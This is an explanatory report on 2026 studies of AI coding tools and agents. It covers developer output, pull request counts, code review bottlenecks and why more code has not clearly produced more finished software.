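*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no such difference in everyday work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Pro. This let Hua compare the same people with and without the higher-scoring model. The study included 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used only Opus 4.8.

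With Fable 5 available, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within seven days (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They didn't slow down without it, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared developers who switched to newer Claude models at other times in 2026 with developers who didn't. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

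The merge rate was a poor test because the group already merged about 93% of its pull requests before the release, which left little room for a rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The weekly count is a better measure, but it would miss a gain if developers used the better model to make larger or more valuable changes. Use of Fable 5 was also uneven. The group named it in 82% of its pull requests in the first three days, but in only 27% after access returned.

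Hua's title therefore claims more than the evidence supports. The study does show that a higher benchmark score did not produce a visible jump in the number of finished changes. A company that pays more for a new model shouldn't assume that its developers will deliver more within weeks.

### More code and more pull requests

Studies that compare developers with and without AI find that they produce more with it. Most of the evidence from before 2025 concerns completion tools. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, which found a 26% increase in completed tasks on average.

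*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Those who started using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would otherwise have, and the gain lasted through the four months. They already had Copilot's completion, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those tools.

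The exact figure is uncertain because the engineers chose whether to use the agents. Busy engineers were more likely to try one, and so were those whose colleagues used one. The odds that an engineer would try Copilot's agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used it as when none had.

Companies often publish a different figure, the share of code that AI writes. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing by the company. This share doesn't show how much more code a company produces. A developer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 while an agent writes 90, or still write 100 while an agent adds 900. AI's share is 90% in both cases, but the total is unchanged in the first and ten times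 as large in the second. Some of the extra code may also be duplicated or belong to features nobody uses.

Outsiders can't easily find out how all this code has affected Anthropic's research. The company gave METR's evaluators a high level of access in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the information could help its competitors.

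### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the average developer opened 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025.

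AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and by about 46% in total at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened across the whole company at once, and could have come from other forms of AI, such as automatic reviewers, or from something unrelated. In total, therefore, AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

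Even the 46% is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. Heavy users gained most, but this may be because productive developers use the tools more.

The developers apparently didn't split each change into several small ones, which would have been the easiest way to game the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours also explain little of the increase in pull requests. But nobody measured what the extra changes were worth. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 per pull request.

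The company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories. Other companies should probably expect less.

### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured what happened after the pull request, which is only a change to the code. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track their engineering teams, and include code, meetings and issues in Jira, a widely used issue tracker. An issue counts as finished once the work is in use.

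Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had just adopted a tool with firms that had not yet adopted one, assuming that both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. The table shows the estimated effects of completion and chat tools, and of agents. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

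| Measure | Completion and chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30%* |
| Commits | +9%* | +20%* |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23%* |
| Finished issues | small increase | small increase |

For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished issues, but not a gain of 5% or 10%, which would be worth a lot to a large firm. Even a 10% gain would be much smaller than the 30% rise in lines of code.

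Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for an issue, and found no sign that issues had become longer. This addresses the objection that firms may have started to put more work into each issue. They also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering staff.

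Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with much larger numbers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows estimated output after adopting completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, as a multiple of output without any of them:

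| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180%, compared with 20% in Chen and Stratton's study. Part of the difference arises because Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had taken up the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had bought them, including people who never used them. If only a quarter of a firm's engineers use agents, a 20% rise across the firm means an 80% rise for those who do. Public GitHub projects also include many personal ones, in which a developer can add thousands of lines without asking anybody. And people may adopt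 a new tool just as they start a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on their recent activity, but this can't account for developers' plans.

The study also covers what happened after release. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat in Google's Play Store, and little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share had hardly any users. Either the extra applications are worse, or people take time to find them. These findings are weak evidence about software that companies write for their own use, which the study doesn't cover.

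### How code review becomes a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI affects the amount and quality of the code developers submit, which together determine reviewers' workload.

Reviewers' available time and the length of each review both limit how much a firm gains from coding agents. As a simplified example, suppose a firm's developers submit 20 pull requests a week, and its reviewers have 25 hours to review them, at one hour each. If agents raise the number to 30, the reviewers can finish only 25, so a 50% rise in pull requests becomes a 25% rise in delivered changes, and the queue grows by five every week. If each review also takes 20% longer, the reviewers finish about 21, and the gain is only 4%. If each takes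 an hour and a half, they finish fewer than 17, and the firm delivers less than it did before it had agents.

Demirer and colleagues describe the whole chain from code to release in a similar way. At each stage, people have to do something with the output of the stage before, such as reviewing it or combining it. If that earlier output grows by a factor of A and people's effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

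[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra output replaces very little human effort. If θ is 0.5, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If σ were 1, tripling the code would raise it by 73%.

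This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. A formula from METR, designed for AI researchers, allows for such a shift. It gives the growth in a person's total output as

U = [βg^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. The table shows U when coding becomes three times as fast. The two shares are roughly those from surveys that define coding narrowly and broadly.

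| Share of time spent on coding | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1 | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.20 |

An assistant that triples the speed of typing new code but helps with nothing else raises a developer's output by only about 10% to 20%. For larger gains, it must also help with debugging, testing and review.

### What one company did about the queue

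At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mostly by letting AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
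| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes received slightly more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. He et al. take this as a sign that the changes were waiting for reviewers rather than being of lower quality.

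Automated review kept the work moving, so a review bottleneck depends partly on policy. In terms of the delegation formula, less human review reduces the effort spent on checking but may raise the share of failures that nobody notices. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, or in bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge. These results are reassuring about failures that appear quickly, but a missing ownership check or a badly placed loyalty scheme could take much longer to cause trouble, and neither measure would detect it.

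*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer, and measures of delivery for the whole organisation didn't improve. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same firms over time.

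### Other explanations for the missing output

Review habits may be changing for reasons other than agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agent activity began. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews by 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. The clearest effect of the agents was that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Developers also tested slightly more.

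This appears to contradict Chen and Stratton, who found that reviews took longer. The settings differ, however, because firms usually require someone to approve a change, while many open-source authors merge their own. Chen and Stratton also compared adopters with firms that hadn't adopted agents, so a trend that affected every firm equally can't explain their result, but it could be explained by firms tightening their review rules when they bought agents. Awan's comparison has a weakness too, because some of the 228 developers may have used AI without leaving a trace in the repository.

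In Hua's sample, almost nobody reviewed the pull requests, and the median one took less than half an hour to merge, yet developers didn't clearly merge more of them with a better model. They had all been using strong models already, so this doesn't compare AI with no AI. But it suggests that something besides review can limit output, such as the time a developer needs to decide what to build and explain it to an agent.

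Timing could also account for part of the gap. Many firms in Chen and Stratton's study had used agents for only a short time when the data ended in March 2026, and at the company with the target, most of the gain came after months of use, so finished issues may rise later. Stronger models have also come out since March. Another possible explanation is that there were no more issues to finish. If the shop's managers approve ten features a quarter, faster developers will finish those ten and spend the rest of their time on other work, such as tidying up old code or fixing small faults that nobody files as issues. The shop might benefit from this work, but a count of finished issues would not include it.

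The review bottleneck is the best-supported of these explanations, because several studies directly observed the queue or the extra work. None shows how much of the gap the bottleneck explains. To find out, a firm would have to give more reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams finished more work.

### What the averages hide about kinds of work

Only He and colleagues give results for different kinds of change. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, 2.1 times as many features and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Maintenance work, such as tests, documentation and dependency updates, grew at about the overall rate, which is a little surprising because such routine changes are among the easiest to delegate. There may be only so much of this work to do. The classification also relied largely on titles, which AI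 writes more uniformly than people do, so some kinds of change may have become easier to recognise. The extra bug fixes might also include repairs to faults that AI had introduced.

The age of the code made a larger difference. Developers who adopted AI made 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Older code is more likely to depend on decisions that nobody documented. But the newer repositories also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not be the cause. The difference between new and old code might also help explain why METR's first trial, in mature projects, found that AI slowed developers down, while the 2022 Copilot experiment, in which developers wrote a self-contained web server, found that it cut the time they needed by more than half.

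These studies provide almost no evidence about the other kinds of work. An analyst who asks an agent for a sales figure usually doesn't open a pull request, so counts of merged code leave out ad hoc reports and one-off queries. A good architectural decision may even lower the count by making later changes unnecessary. If the shop decides against a separate stock service, for example, it saves weeks of work that would have looked like high output.

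A trial could measure each kind of work separately, but it would have to be large. Suppose the time a task takes typically differs from its estimate by a factor of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving, a trial would need about 300 tasks of each kind, half done with AI and half without. Eight kinds of work would need about 2,400 tasks, three times as many as METR's second trial. METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI even for that trial.
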